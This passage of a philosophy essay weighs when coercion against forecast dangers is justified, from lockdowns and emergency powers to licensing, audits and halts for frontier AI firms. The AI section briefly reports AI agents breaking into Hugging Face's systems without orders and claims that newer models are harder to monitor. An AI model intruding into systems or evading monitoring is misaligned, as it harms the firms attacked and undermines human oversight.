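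| | *d* | *dH* (millions of days) | *Nc* (millions of days) | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lockdown | 1 percentage point | 14.6 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Milder rule | 0.8 points | 11.7 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| What the strict lockdown adds to the milder rule | 0.2 points | 2.9 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

The strict lockdown passes the test if the only alternative is to do nothing. But another option provides most of its benefit with a quarter of the burden, and the strict lockdown's additional protection is not worth the additional burden. Lazar's method of comparing options in pairs would therefore rule it out.

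The calculation depends on how much the rule lowers the risk, not on how large the risk is. Cutting a risk from 50% to 49% does as much expected good as cutting it from 2% to 1%. But experts often disagree about this reduction, *d*. Suppose the milder rule is not available, half the experts think the strict lockdown would lower the risk by 1.2 points, and the other half think it would lower it by only 0.1. If the government weights both groups equally, its estimate is 0.65 points, just below the roughly 0.68 at which the lockdown breaks even. If it gives the first group 54% of the weight, the lockdown passes. A government that wants to impose a lockdown can easily persuade itself that the first group is slightly more reliable.

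Van der Vossen gives another reason not to rely on expected value alone. If there is a 90% chance that a particular man is about to kill innocent people, killing him may be justified. But suppose ninety people in a group of a hundred are certainly about to do so, and nobody knows which ninety. Killing one person at random from the group seems wrong, although the chance that he is a killer is also 90%.

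### When each person has a separate complaint

The government in the example might achieve the same one-point reduction by conscripting 1,000 doctors to detect early cases at border clinics for a year. Suppose each doctor would count the year as completely lost. Together they would lose 365,000 days, and the expected benefit is forty times as large.

Some philosophers think even this is not enough, because nobody experiences the total. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers for about fifteen minutes. However many viewers there are, their annoyance does not seem to outweigh his pain. These philosophers hold that each person has a separate complaint whose strength depends on what she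 stands to lose, and that a policy must be justifiable to the person with the strongest complaint.

Each doctor's complaint against conscription is worth 365 days. A resident whom the doctors would protect has a much weaker complaint against not conscripting them, worth about a day and a half, because conscription would lower her chance of dying by only 1 in 10,000. If these are the complaints that count, the government must not conscript the doctors.

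Others would consider the complaint of whoever would actually die in the epidemic, even though nobody yet knows who that is. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) explains that such complaints must still be reduced in proportion to how unlikely the harm is. A death takes away 14,600 days, but the doctors lower its probability by only one percentage point, so the complaint is worth 146 days. The doctors' complaints are stronger unless the reduction in risk is at least 2.5 points. However, some philosophers would add up complaints if each is strong enough to be relevant to the opposing complaint. If a complaint worth 146 days is relevant to one worth 365, the 100,000 possible deaths easily outweigh the doctors' year.

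Steuwer thinks it matters whether the victim's identity is already settled. He discusses two cases from Michael Otsuka in which a government must release a hazard over either Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose his leg, or California, where exactly one of forty million people will die. If the Californian will die because of a gene she already has, Steuwer gives her the full complaint against death, which outweighs Bob's. If a giant roulette wheel will select the victim at random, he gives each Californian only a tiny complaint, and the government may release the hazard over California. Otsuka would release it over Florida in both cases. Otsuka's answer is easier to accept, since releasing the hazard over California would certainly kill one person in either case.

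Compensation can make the two approaches agree more often. If money could fully make up for a doctor's lost year, the ten million residents could each pay the equivalent of 53 minutes and gain a day and a half of expected life. But enough doctors might then volunteer for the same pay, making conscription unnecessary. Coercion would be easier to defend if there were too few doctors, or no time to recruit them.

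### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Suppose a rule would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so a cost-benefit analysis could justify very heavy burdens. Curran cites an estimate that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. If their lives count too, a reduction of one in a trillion saves a hundred lives in expectation. But nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish one in a trillion from zero, so anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can produce a calculation that favours coercion.

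The alternative has the opposite difficulty. At the same forty years per death, a one-in-a-million reduction is worth about 21 minutes to each person. If the strongest individual complaint always takes priority, a government is not allowed to make even one person give up an hour to save 8,000 lives in expectation. Considering the complaints of those who would actually die does not solve this, because everyone would die and everyone's complaint is the same size.

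Precautionary principles, which call for action against serious threats before science has proved them, do not solve the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* raises the question of how plausible a threat must be and mentions the criticism that they can be paralyzing. For example, a ban on a new vaccine might prevent an unknown disaster, but it might also allow an epidemic that the vaccine would have stopped.

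It would be arbitrary to let governments ignore any danger below a fixed probability, and doing so would permit many small risks that together are serious. It is better to require some evidence for *d* that other people can examine, such as a known mechanism or a record of near misses. If the only argument for a rule is that a disaster is possible, the people the rule covers are threats only in the weakest sense that Steinhoff distinguishes. When the evidence is weak, governments can still impose small burdens, such as keeping records, while they look for more evidence.

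### What an emergency permits

Huemer (2013), in *The Problem of Political Authority*, argues that a passenger's permission to make others bail out a lifeboat at gunpoint is too narrow to support a state's general right to make people obey. In a passage quoted in an Econlib review, he says the passenger needs a well-justified plan for saving the boat. She must also be justified in believing that the plan's expected benefits are very large, and much larger than its expected harms. She may not make the others scoop water into the boat, pray to Poseidon or give $50 to her friend Sally.

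By this test, the strict lockdown would probably be impermissible even if no milder rule were available, because its expected benefit is only one and a half times the harm it causes. In a comment below the review, Huemer admits he has no precise account of how large the benefit must be. He says it would count against his theory if people found it acceptable to violate a right in order to prevent a harm only slightly worse than the violation.

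In an essay for Cato Unbound, Huemer applies the same limits to governments. If a war of all against all would break out without a government, the government may use the minimum coercion necessary to prevent it. That does not justify using coercion to subsidize farms or send rockets to Mars. On his view, a state's right to enforce a rule depends on what the rule requires.

A lifeboat emergency is over in a few hours, but many dangers last much longer. Suppose the boat has a slow leak and will be at sea for months. The passengers need someone to inspect the hull, draw up a rota and settle disputes about whose turn it is. Several rotas would work, as long as everyone follows the same one. Renzo argues in his essay for Bleeding Heart Libertarians that people need an authority to choose between workable plans, and that it must have some room for error. If Bob is in charge and in good faith chooses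 a longer route than necessary, the others should still row. But he may not order them to dance for him, just as an employer may not decide whom her employees date.

Huemer objects that nobody thinks a corporation is entitled to commit occasional wrongs as long as they are not too unreasonable. He adds that any large institution will make moral errors, but will make more if people believe it is entitled to make them. Renzo agrees that people should condemn serious injustices by the state and demand that it make amends, but he thinks the state can still have authority.

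Renzo is right that people can't deal with a lasting danger if each of them obeys only the orders she would have given herself. That is a reason to let officials choose among reasonable ways of averting the danger, but not to let them use their powers for other purposes. Coercion to avert a lasting danger also has no natural end. In Huemer's case, the passenger with the gun has no excuse for using it once everyone is ashore, but a government that guards against epidemics can always say that another may be coming.

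### When nothing happens

A government that prevents an epidemic may have no visible evidence that it did so, unlike people bailing out a boat, who can see the water level fall. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, notes that most theories of emergency government assume a danger that is already present or about to arrive. Under these theories, the public can approve afterwards of leaders who broke the normal rules to stop it. But if leaders act on a forecast and succeed, the disaster never occurs, so the public never sees the emergency that was supposed to justify breaking the rules.

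People can learn little from the absence of a disaster, as the strict lockdown shows. Suppose the lockdown either lowers the risk of an epidemic from 2% to 1% or does nothing. A resident who thinks these equally likely, and then sees no epidemic, should raise her confidence that it lowered the risk from 50% to only 50.3%. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) makes a similar point about states with advanced digital administration, where a lack of recorded incidents may mean either that officials dealt with the risks or that nobody reported them.

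In 1976, the Ford administration had to decide how to respond to a possible flu epidemic that never came. According to AEI's *Unmasking Scientific Expertise*, even after it was clear that there was no epidemic, advocates of precaution thought underreacting was far more dangerous than overreacting. The lack of an epidemic didn't prove them wrong, because a reasonable precaution against a small risk will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

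Researchers can sometimes compare places that acted with places that did not. Dahlquist and Kugelberg cite a study in which Chinese cities that introduced COVID-19 controls earlier reported fewer cases. Researchers cannot make this kind of comparison for a catastrophe that would affect the whole world at once.

Later approval cannot make coercion legitimate, even if everyone can see that it worked. The passengers who acted on a hunch had no right to force others to row, even if they reached land. They owed the people they forced a justification at the time. Legitimacy therefore has to depend on what a government knew when it used force, and on whether others could check its reasons and limit its powers.

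### Safeguards

A government should say in advance what evidence will allow it to use emergency powers. Otherwise, officials can lower the standard whenever they want the powers. According to *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020), international human rights law already requires an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The law also limits governments to measures that are strictly required and do not discriminate. For a danger that is only forecast, the trigger has to be something officials can measure before the harm occurs, such as the height of a river upstream or the number of infected travellers. Since nobody can foresee every danger, a legislature could also hold a special vote to authorize emergency powers for a few weeks.

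Someone other than the officials who use these powers should then review them regularly. On Dahlquist and Kugelberg's view, cities would have to stop disinfecting public spaces once experts agreed that it was useless, so someone has to keep checking the research. Publishing the estimates of *c* and *d* would let outsiders dispute them. A review can begin a few days after a restriction takes effect, so it does not have to delay urgent action.

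Emergency powers should also expire unless the legislature renews them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's argument that during the twentieth century such powers increasingly outlasted the emergencies that justified them. An expiry date makes those who want to keep a power argue for it again. It can still fail if governments renew the power repeatedly, a danger discussed in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), which compares emergency controls in blockchains with those in democracies. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence both for supporters' claim that a restriction works and for opponents' claim that there was never any danger, so renewal should require fresh evidence that the danger persists. If it persists for many years, the legislature should deal with it through ordinary laws.

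Individuals need a right to appeal for an exemption because rules are based on averages. A lockdown is much worse than average for someone who lives with a violent partner, and it may be pointless for someone who is already immune. But a person should not win an appeal merely by showing that the rule would work without her compliance, since almost everyone could show the same.

Finally, people whose burden is much greater than an easy rescue would require should receive compensation, whether or not the danger turns out to have been real. If the government paid only for false alarms, people would have to prove that the disaster would not have happened even without the precaution, which is usually impossible after a successful precaution. Paying according to the burden avoids this problem and gives officials a reason not to exaggerate the danger, though they may wait too long to act if the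 money comes out of their own department's budget.

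## Mandatory oversight of dangerous technology

Lockdowns restrict ordinary people, most of whom add almost nothing to the danger. When the danger comes from a new technology, a government can often regulate a handful of firms instead. Mandatory oversight means legally required reporting, auditing, licensing or halting of an activity, backed by penalties. It is coercion, like making Mara row, but a firm has different excuses.

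### How firms differ from citizens

Some dangerous technologies are controlled by very few firms. If any one of these firms could cause a catastrophe alone, stopping that firm lowers the risk whatever the others do, as in the earlier example of ten actors. The firm therefore cannot use Mara's excuse.

A firm's claim to be left alone is also arguably weaker than a person's. Inspecting a laboratory does not touch anyone's body or confine anyone at home. A libertarian can reply that people don't lose their rights by going into business together, and that closing a firm takes away its owners' property and its employees' work. That is true, but most large firms also have limited liability, so their shareholders can lose only what they have invested. The owners could agree on this limit with lenders and customers, but only the law can impose it on a stranger whom the firm injures.

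Limited liability matters a great deal when a firm could do far more damage than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth €10 billion runs a 1% risk of doing €10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is €100 billion, but the owners can expect to lose only €100 million, a thousandth of it. The threat of a lawsuit is usually a milder form of coercion than licensing, but it will not make them careful enough.

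Competition gives firms an excuse that the passengers in the lifeboat did not have. Suppose two firms are racing to build the same technology, and the first to finish will use it. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if the careful firm wins and 6% if its careless rival does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 4%. If the careful firm drops out, the risk rises to 6%, while a rule that held both firms to the careful firm's standard would lower it to 2%. The careful firm can therefore refuse to stop alone and, without contradicting itself, ask for a rule that binds both.

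### Many small harms and a few large risks

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilization if technological development continued and the world stayed roughly as it is, with police who cannot reliably prevent crimes and no effective global government. He hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one black ball, and describes four ways a technology could devastate civilization.

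| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | What restraint by one actor achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five semi-skilled people can make a virus in a year that kills billions | Any one of many small groups | A little, because other groups remain |
| 2a | A nuclear power can destroy its enemy safely by striking first | A few powerful actors with strong incentives | Perhaps a great deal, unless a rival acts instead |
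| 2b | Global warming is several times worse than it really is | A great many actors, each doing slight damage | Almost nothing |
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | People who believe they are acting safely | Nothing, unless someone finds the mistake first |

In Type 2b, many individually insignificant actors have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilization. Bostrom imagines that greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C rather than 3°C. Nobody in this scenario can cause the catastrophe alone, and each driver's or factory owner's emissions change almost nothing. This is an accumulative harm on a civilizational scale, and the best argument for coercion is that only a general rule can prevent it.

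Firms that develop a dangerous technology usually resemble Type 2a more closely. Bostrom's most useful example is a variation on the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance, and that the scientists needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build the bomb first. Neither side in this story wants a disaster, but each accepts a risk to the whole world because it fears what the other will do.

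Bostrom points out that in both versions of Type 2 the incentives would move people with ordinary motives. In Type 1, the danger comes from the rare person who wants mass destruction and is unlikely to care about a fine. Penalties should therefore deter firms in Type 2 more effectively than they deter such people, and they need not deter every firm. In Type 1, stopping almost everyone may not be enough. Suppose 10,000 small groups each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of releasing Bostrom's virus. Even if the police stopped 99% of them, the remaining hundred would together have a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years.

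Bostrom considers four ways of protecting a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two hold only limited promise. Stopping technological development everywhere is unrealistic, and he considers permanent stagnation itself a catastrophe. Robin Hanson, an economist, replies in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone looking for overlooked benefits should also look for overlooked costs.

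Hanson's point is fair. The possibility that a black ball exists also does not show that any particular firm is about to draw one. If that possibility were enough to justify coercion, governments could restrict almost any inventor. The hypothesis does give governments a good reason to find out what firms are doing, since they cannot recognize a black ball without information.

### A libertarian's worry about freedom

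Huemer denies that any state has authority, but in *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer, 2020) he presents an argument for very intrusive coercion. He says he did not think there was a very strong argument against libertarianism until he considered where technology is heading.

Huemer argues that as technology advances, it becomes more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can nearly always use it for bad ends. A device that lets an amateur design a well-behaved kitten might also let her design a virus that spreads like COVID-19 and kills like AIDS. If this trend continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity easily. Huemer does not assume that people are evil, only that among eight billion of them, at least one will think that destroying everything is a good idea.

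He finds a difficulty with every solution he considers:

- **Controlling the most dangerous technologies.** This has worked so far because there are few of them, but nobody can anticipate every future method of mass destruction.
- **Building defences.** Destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. During the Cold War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile defence, the United States would simply build more missiles.
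- **Monitoring everyone at all times**, including government officials, so that others can intervene as soon as someone tries to destroy the world.

Huemer asks his readers for a better idea. Some suggest monitoring the machines rather than the people, but he answers that people would find a way to disable the monitoring software. One reader proposes making manufacturers heavily liable for what their customers do, so that they would check buyers carefully. This might work for guns, but the calculation about limited liability shows why it would be too weak for a technology that could kill millions.

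Another reader objects that constant surveillance would make future lives worse. If it made them half as good, that would be as bad as losing half of them. Even if surveillance removed all the danger, it would then be worthwhile only if humanity had less than an even chance of surviving without it. Huemer would say this condition is met, because he is almost certain that if any individual could use a technology to destroy humanity, someone would do so within a year. But no such technology exists, and the case for surveillance is much weaker for a technology that would kill everybody with a probability of 10%.

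His argument is more persuasive as a reason to regulate firms early. While a technology still requires expensive equipment and hundreds of specialists, officials can watch a few buildings. Once anyone can use it at home, governments may have to either watch everyone or accept the danger. Inspecting ten firms now is much less coercive than monitoring eight billion people later, so even a libertarian who fears a surveillance state has a reason to prefer it. The argument fails if the technology will spread whatever the government does to those firms, because people would then have to put up with both the inspections and the mass monitoring.

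### How the Montreal Protocol treats countries that stay out

Governments have already applied a general rule to a harm that many actors each contribute to slightly. The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as those once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. A country that stayed out could have kept selling the chemicals while benefiting from other countries' efforts to protect the ozone layer.

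The treaty therefore restricts trade with countries that have not joined. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*, each party had to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-parties as of 1 January 1990, and exports to them as of 1 January 1993. Bans on other groups followed, some in 2004. The parties also had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties. They must discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, but the treaty exempts technology for recycling or replacing them.

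The rules became stricter over time. In an earlier version of the article, also published by UNEP, the 1993 export ban applied only to parties in a special category for developing countries, but in the later version it applies to every party. The World Trade Organization explains in *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* that the treaty also relies on compulsory import and export licences.

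Trade bans against countries outside a treaty can work because those countries lose more as membership grows. Suppose a country gains 10 by staying out but loses 15 times the share of world trade that members close to it. If members make up a third of the market, the country loses 5 and stays out. Once they make up more than two thirds, it loses more than 10 and joins, which increases the loss for those still outside. The last countries may need little more persuasion than knowing that everyone else has joined.

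The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. The trade bans are unlikely to be the only reason so many countries joined, since firms developed substitutes for many of the chemicals and few countries had an industry that depended on making them. A technology that could bring its owners great wealth or military power would be harder to control in this way.

Under an exemption in the treaty, a country that has not joined may still trade if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted the data to prove it. The parties require such a country to comply with the controls, but not to accept their authority. Steinhoff's objection to Renzo, that refusing to accept authority is not in itself a threat, would therefore not apply to the Montreal Protocol.

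### Whether voluntary measures are enough for frontier AI

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, is a harder case because people still disagree about how dangerous it is. A few companies build these models, and many of their researchers and executives say future versions could cause a catastrophe. Under the necessity condition, governments should not use coercion if voluntary restraint by these companies would prevent such a catastrophe.

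In 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, Juvshik points out that nobody could enforce the pause. He compares firms that continue training to people who ride the subway without paying. Each firm has a financial reason to let its competitors do the careful work, so he concludes that any rules must have penalties.

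The comparison is useful, though Juvshik weakens it by calling AI itself a public good. AI companies exclude people who don't pay. The public good is the safety that careful development provides.

Events in 2026 provide a better test than the letter did. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used to promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It revised this policy in February, and Semafor reported then that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The careful firm in the race above reasons the same way, and this reasoning may be right. But the promise no longer applies when competition is closest, which is when firms are most tempted to take risks.

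Some companies did stop parts of their work that summer. In July, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate its progress in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

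These pauses show that companies can stop without coercion, at least briefly, but they are weak evidence that companies will stop enough. Both companies acted after something had gone wrong with their own systems, and each decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. A company that has just embarrassed itself also has more reason to pause than a competitor that has not.

On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. It might still work if every company keeps its word, but if each independently has a 95% chance of doing so for a year, the chance that all six do is only 74%. If penalties raised each company's reliability to 99%, the chance that all six comply would rise to 94%.

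An opponent of coercion could fairly say that the accord is too new to judge. But the accord's supporters have not yet solved the problem behind Anthropic's revised policy, that a company may be willing to stop only if others stop too. The passengers who would row if they could count on fourteen others had the same problem. A law can help by assuring such a company that its rivals face the same penalty. Juvshik notes that in April 2023 OpenAI itself said powerful AI systems needed regulation, while it continued to roll out GPT-4.

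### The binding rules so far

The European Union has gone furthest. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to penalize them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

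The power to keep a model off the market may matter more than the fine. Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion could gain €5 billion by releasing a model six months early. A fine of 3% would be €1.2 billion, so the company would break the rule even if it were certain to be fined. If a quarter of its sales were in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it €10 billion in sales.

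Enforcing the rules requires people who understand the models. The EU unit that evaluates them has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit is too small to check what companies tell it, honest companies will bear compliance costs that dishonest ones avoid.

By November, the Commission had begun with its mildest power, requesting information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. According to the same report, it also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter, published by an organization that favours stronger AI regulation, also describes an open letter from three other advocacy groups. They complain that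 the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to develop ways to verify those declarations.

Binding rules in the United States include state laws such as Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026. Uuk cites surveys in which voters named AI and data centres among their reasons for giving the Democrats both chambers of Congress in November. That may make a national law more likely, but there is none yet, so a company's legal duties still depend partly on where it does business.

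### Four forms of oversight

The arguments for oversight support some kinds more strongly than others. The table lists four measures, from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | What the firm must do | Main argument for it | Where the argument runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Keep records and notify the government of dangerous incidents | Easy rescue | When the details would cost the firm a great deal and help nobody avoid harm |
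| Audit | Let independent inspectors test its claims | A general rule | When a firm's work could not plausibly add to the danger |
| Licensing | Get permission before a dangerous step | Shared harm | When the regulator can't identify the danger it is guarding against |
| Halt | Stop, for a time or permanently | Shared harm, together with a general rule | When a milder measure would prevent most of the harm, or rivals would carry on |

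The order is only approximate, since it also depends on how long each measure lasts. A company might rather stop for two weeks than spend ten years applying for licences.

The duty of easy rescue supports requiring companies to report dangers they discover, even if most experts think a catastrophe unlikely. The teenagers who watched a man drown in a Florida pond needed only to make a phone call. A company that learns its system has broken into another company's computers is in much the same position, because a warning is easy to give and may let others protect themselves. The duty applies even if the company did not cause the danger, as when it discovers a serious fault in a competitor's system. It may not require a company to hand over trade secrets. Some information, such as instructions for making a virus, is itself dangerous to circulate, but officials can receive such reports in confidence.

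Audits are more expensive and intrusive than reporting, because outsiders see what the company would rather keep private. The duty of easy rescue supports them less clearly, but a general rule requiring them has a strong justification. Companies that cut corners have the most reason to submit false reports, so the government can't rely on reports to decide which companies to inspect. It must inspect them all or choose some at random, although most audits will find nothing wrong. An honest company can't object that its own audit is unnecessary, because nobody could have known this beforehand. It also gains some assurance that its rivals are telling the truth.

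Licensing reverses the usual presumption that people may act until someone shows that they shouldn't. It therefore needs the stronger argument that firms are together imposing an unjust risk on others. Brennan's clean hands principle supplies that argument, but it allows risks that are part of a fair system that also benefits the people exposed. AI companies can argue that their products will help cure diseases, including those of people who never agreed to the risk. This is a serious reply if the benefits will reach those people and the company has taken reasonable precautions, and a licence can require the company to show that it has taken them.

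A halt prevents beneficial uses as well as dangerous ones. Suppose a new technology would save 100,000 lives a year but might also cause a catastrophe that kills a billion people. The table compares a licensing system that delays the technology by three months with a one-year halt.

| | Reduction in the risk of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Lives lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 0.08 percentage points | 800,000 | 25,000 |
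| One-year halt | 0.10 points | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| What the halt adds to licensing | 0.02 points | 200,000 | 75,000 |

The halt looks excellent compared with doing nothing, but its advantage over licensing is fewer than three expected lives saved for each life lost because of it. A small error in the estimated risk could reverse that result. A halt would be easier to justify if licensing could not work, for example because the regulator could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

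A halt must also end safely. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that banning only the *use* of powerful AI might be dangerous because research could continue. When the ban ended, companies might suddenly release much stronger systems that nobody had tested gradually in the real world. Halting training as well avoids this but is harder to enforce. Either way, the government should use the halt to learn what would make it safe to resume.

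Sterri and Skjelbred mainly ask how a long ban could win public support. They discuss a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that it might be better to allow AI accidents and use them to persuade people that AI is dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is permissible and suggest using workers' anger at rapid automation instead. Both strategies involve letting people be harmed when someone could have protected them. A government that argues from the duty of rescue cannot easily adopt either, because the people harmed before the ban also have a claim to protection.

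Fairness helps to distribute the burden of all four measures. A firm that skips safety work leaves its competitors worse off, unlike a person who refuses a measles vaccine in a well-protected country. If five companies each spend €200 million a year on safety tests and a sixth spends nothing, the sixth can charge lower prices and take their customers. The five can fairly complain, and charging the sixth €200 million a year would resolve their complaint. Fairness alone would not justify closing the sixth company, which would require evidence that its untested products are dangerous.

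### Disputed risk

Companies can object that most of these calculations use invented probabilities and that experts disagree about the real ones. Someone who thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is close to zero will see licensing as a large burden with no benefit.

A narrow range of expert estimates can be wrong even when the experts understand the subject better than anyone else. Bostrom recounts that before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. It was 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Their mistake does not show that today's pessimists about AI are right.

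Governments can investigate past incidents without first settling the dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can do serious damage that nobody ordered, though not that they can kill everyone. This evidence meets a reasonable standard for compulsory reporting and probably for audits, but an indefinite halt would require evidence of a much graver danger. AI companies also hold much of the evidence that could settle the dispute, so a company that refuses to disclose it has weak grounds for objecting that the government has not proved its case.

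### Rivals abroad

Even if every company in a country obeys the rules, companies elsewhere may not. Juvshik suggests that China and Japan could free-ride if the United States alone regulated AI research. Restraint by law-abiding companies protects nobody if it merely allows more reckless ones to overtake them.

This objection is strongest against a halt. In the race between the careful firm and its careless rival, if the rival is abroad, halting the careful firm raises the risk from 4% to 6%. If an audit instead lowers the careful firm's own risk from 2% to 1% but slows it down, so that its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 45%, the overall risk is 0.45 × 1% + 0.55 × 6%, or about 3.8%, slightly below the original 4%. The audit raises the overall risk only if the careful firm's chance of winning falls below 40%. The threat from abroad is therefore a reason to make oversight quick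 and to be wary of halting one side alone, but it does not justify exempting companies from all oversight.

A country can also regulate foreign firms that want to sell to its residents. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, yet they have to answer the European Commission's questions. This works less well for a company that can do without European customers, or for a government that develops the technology for its own army.

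### Protecting established companies

Large companies may welcome regulation because it is harder for small ones to bear. If compliance costs €20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, but 20% for one with €100 million. When an established company asks for a licensing system, its competitors have reason to ask whether it cares more about protecting the public or limiting competition.

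It is better to base the duties on how dangerous an activity is, and the fees on revenue where possible, than to exempt small companies, which is the usual remedy. A small laboratory that lets a virus escape can do as much harm as a large one. Under this approach, a start-up whose products pose little risk would have few duties, and one with a dangerous product would have the same duties as a large company but pay less for its inspections. Large companies would still have some advantage because they can afford more lawyers, but a small company would lose business only where its work would endanger others.

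Regulators should also be able to justify each requirement by the danger it reduces. None of the arguments for coercion supports a rule that only keeps newcomers out, even if established companies sincerely believe in it.

### Giving the state too much power

A government may be more dangerous than the companies it regulates. One of Huemer's readers objects that states have been the best means of destroying whole peoples. In the comments on *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer agrees that governments create existential risks, but says this does not solve the problem of dangerous individuals. He thinks a technology capable of destroying humanity is far safer if only the largest governments have it than if everyone does, because almost any large group of people will want to survive unless its members were selected for madness.

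Huemer compares governments with eight billion individuals, not with a few companies. A company's directors also want to survive. A government could misuse AI without destroying humanity, for example by using powerful models to watch its opponents or by threatening to withhold a licence from a company that criticizes it. Inspectors who learn how a dangerous model works might pass the knowledge to the army.

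These dangers grow as oversight becomes more intrusive. Officials can use the power to license every new model against a company much more easily than a duty to report incidents. The agency that grants licences should therefore be independent of the departments that buy or use AI, as well as subject to the usual safeguards of judicial review and powers that expire. The case for compulsory licensing is much weaker in a country without independent courts, even though the technology is just as dangerous there.

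### Coercion between states

If a government may coerce a firm that endangers others, other governments might be allowed to coerce a state that refuses to regulate its firms. The shared-harm argument applies fairly directly to states. A country that lets its factories destroy the ozone layer harms people everywhere, and they have the same reason to stop it as they would to stop a factory next door. A general rule can again be necessary, because each country may refuse to act unless the rest do.

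The rescue argument is more disputed. On Valentini's account, a wholly independent country would owe foreigners only beneficence. But a country that lets its firms endanger the world is exposing its neighbours to a risk, not just failing to rescue them. They can demand that any state stop doing this, even a wholly independent one.

States differ from firms in other respects, though. No court above them can enforce its decisions, so the country applying pressure often judges its own case. A state can also fight back, and trade sanctions harm ordinary people who may have no influence over their government.

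Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol are the easiest form of pressure to defend. They are less destructive than force, they can be limited to the goods that cause the harm, and a country can escape them by changing what it does. A similar agreement on AI might restrict sales of specialized computer chips to countries that refuse inspections, but exempt any country that accepts inspections without signing the treaty. It would have to bind its own members just as strictly, because if the countries that make the chips refused inspections themselves, the restriction would mainly protect their lead.

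Military force is almost never proportionate. Suppose that bombing a foreign laboratory would reduce the risk of human extinction but has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The expected death toll is ten million. With eight billion people alive, the attack would have to lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.125 percentage points to save as many lives as it is expected to take. Huemer requires the expected benefits to be much larger than the expected harms. If they must be ten times as large, the reduction would have to be 1.25 points. Nobody can currently estimate the danger from a particular laboratory that precisely, and the country under attack would have good reason to dispute the estimate.

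So far, governments have mostly tried persuasion. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the American elections in November, and is working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. A shared body of experts could be valuable even without the power to punish, because a state that wants to restrict trade with another would have to defend its evidence to people it did not appoint.
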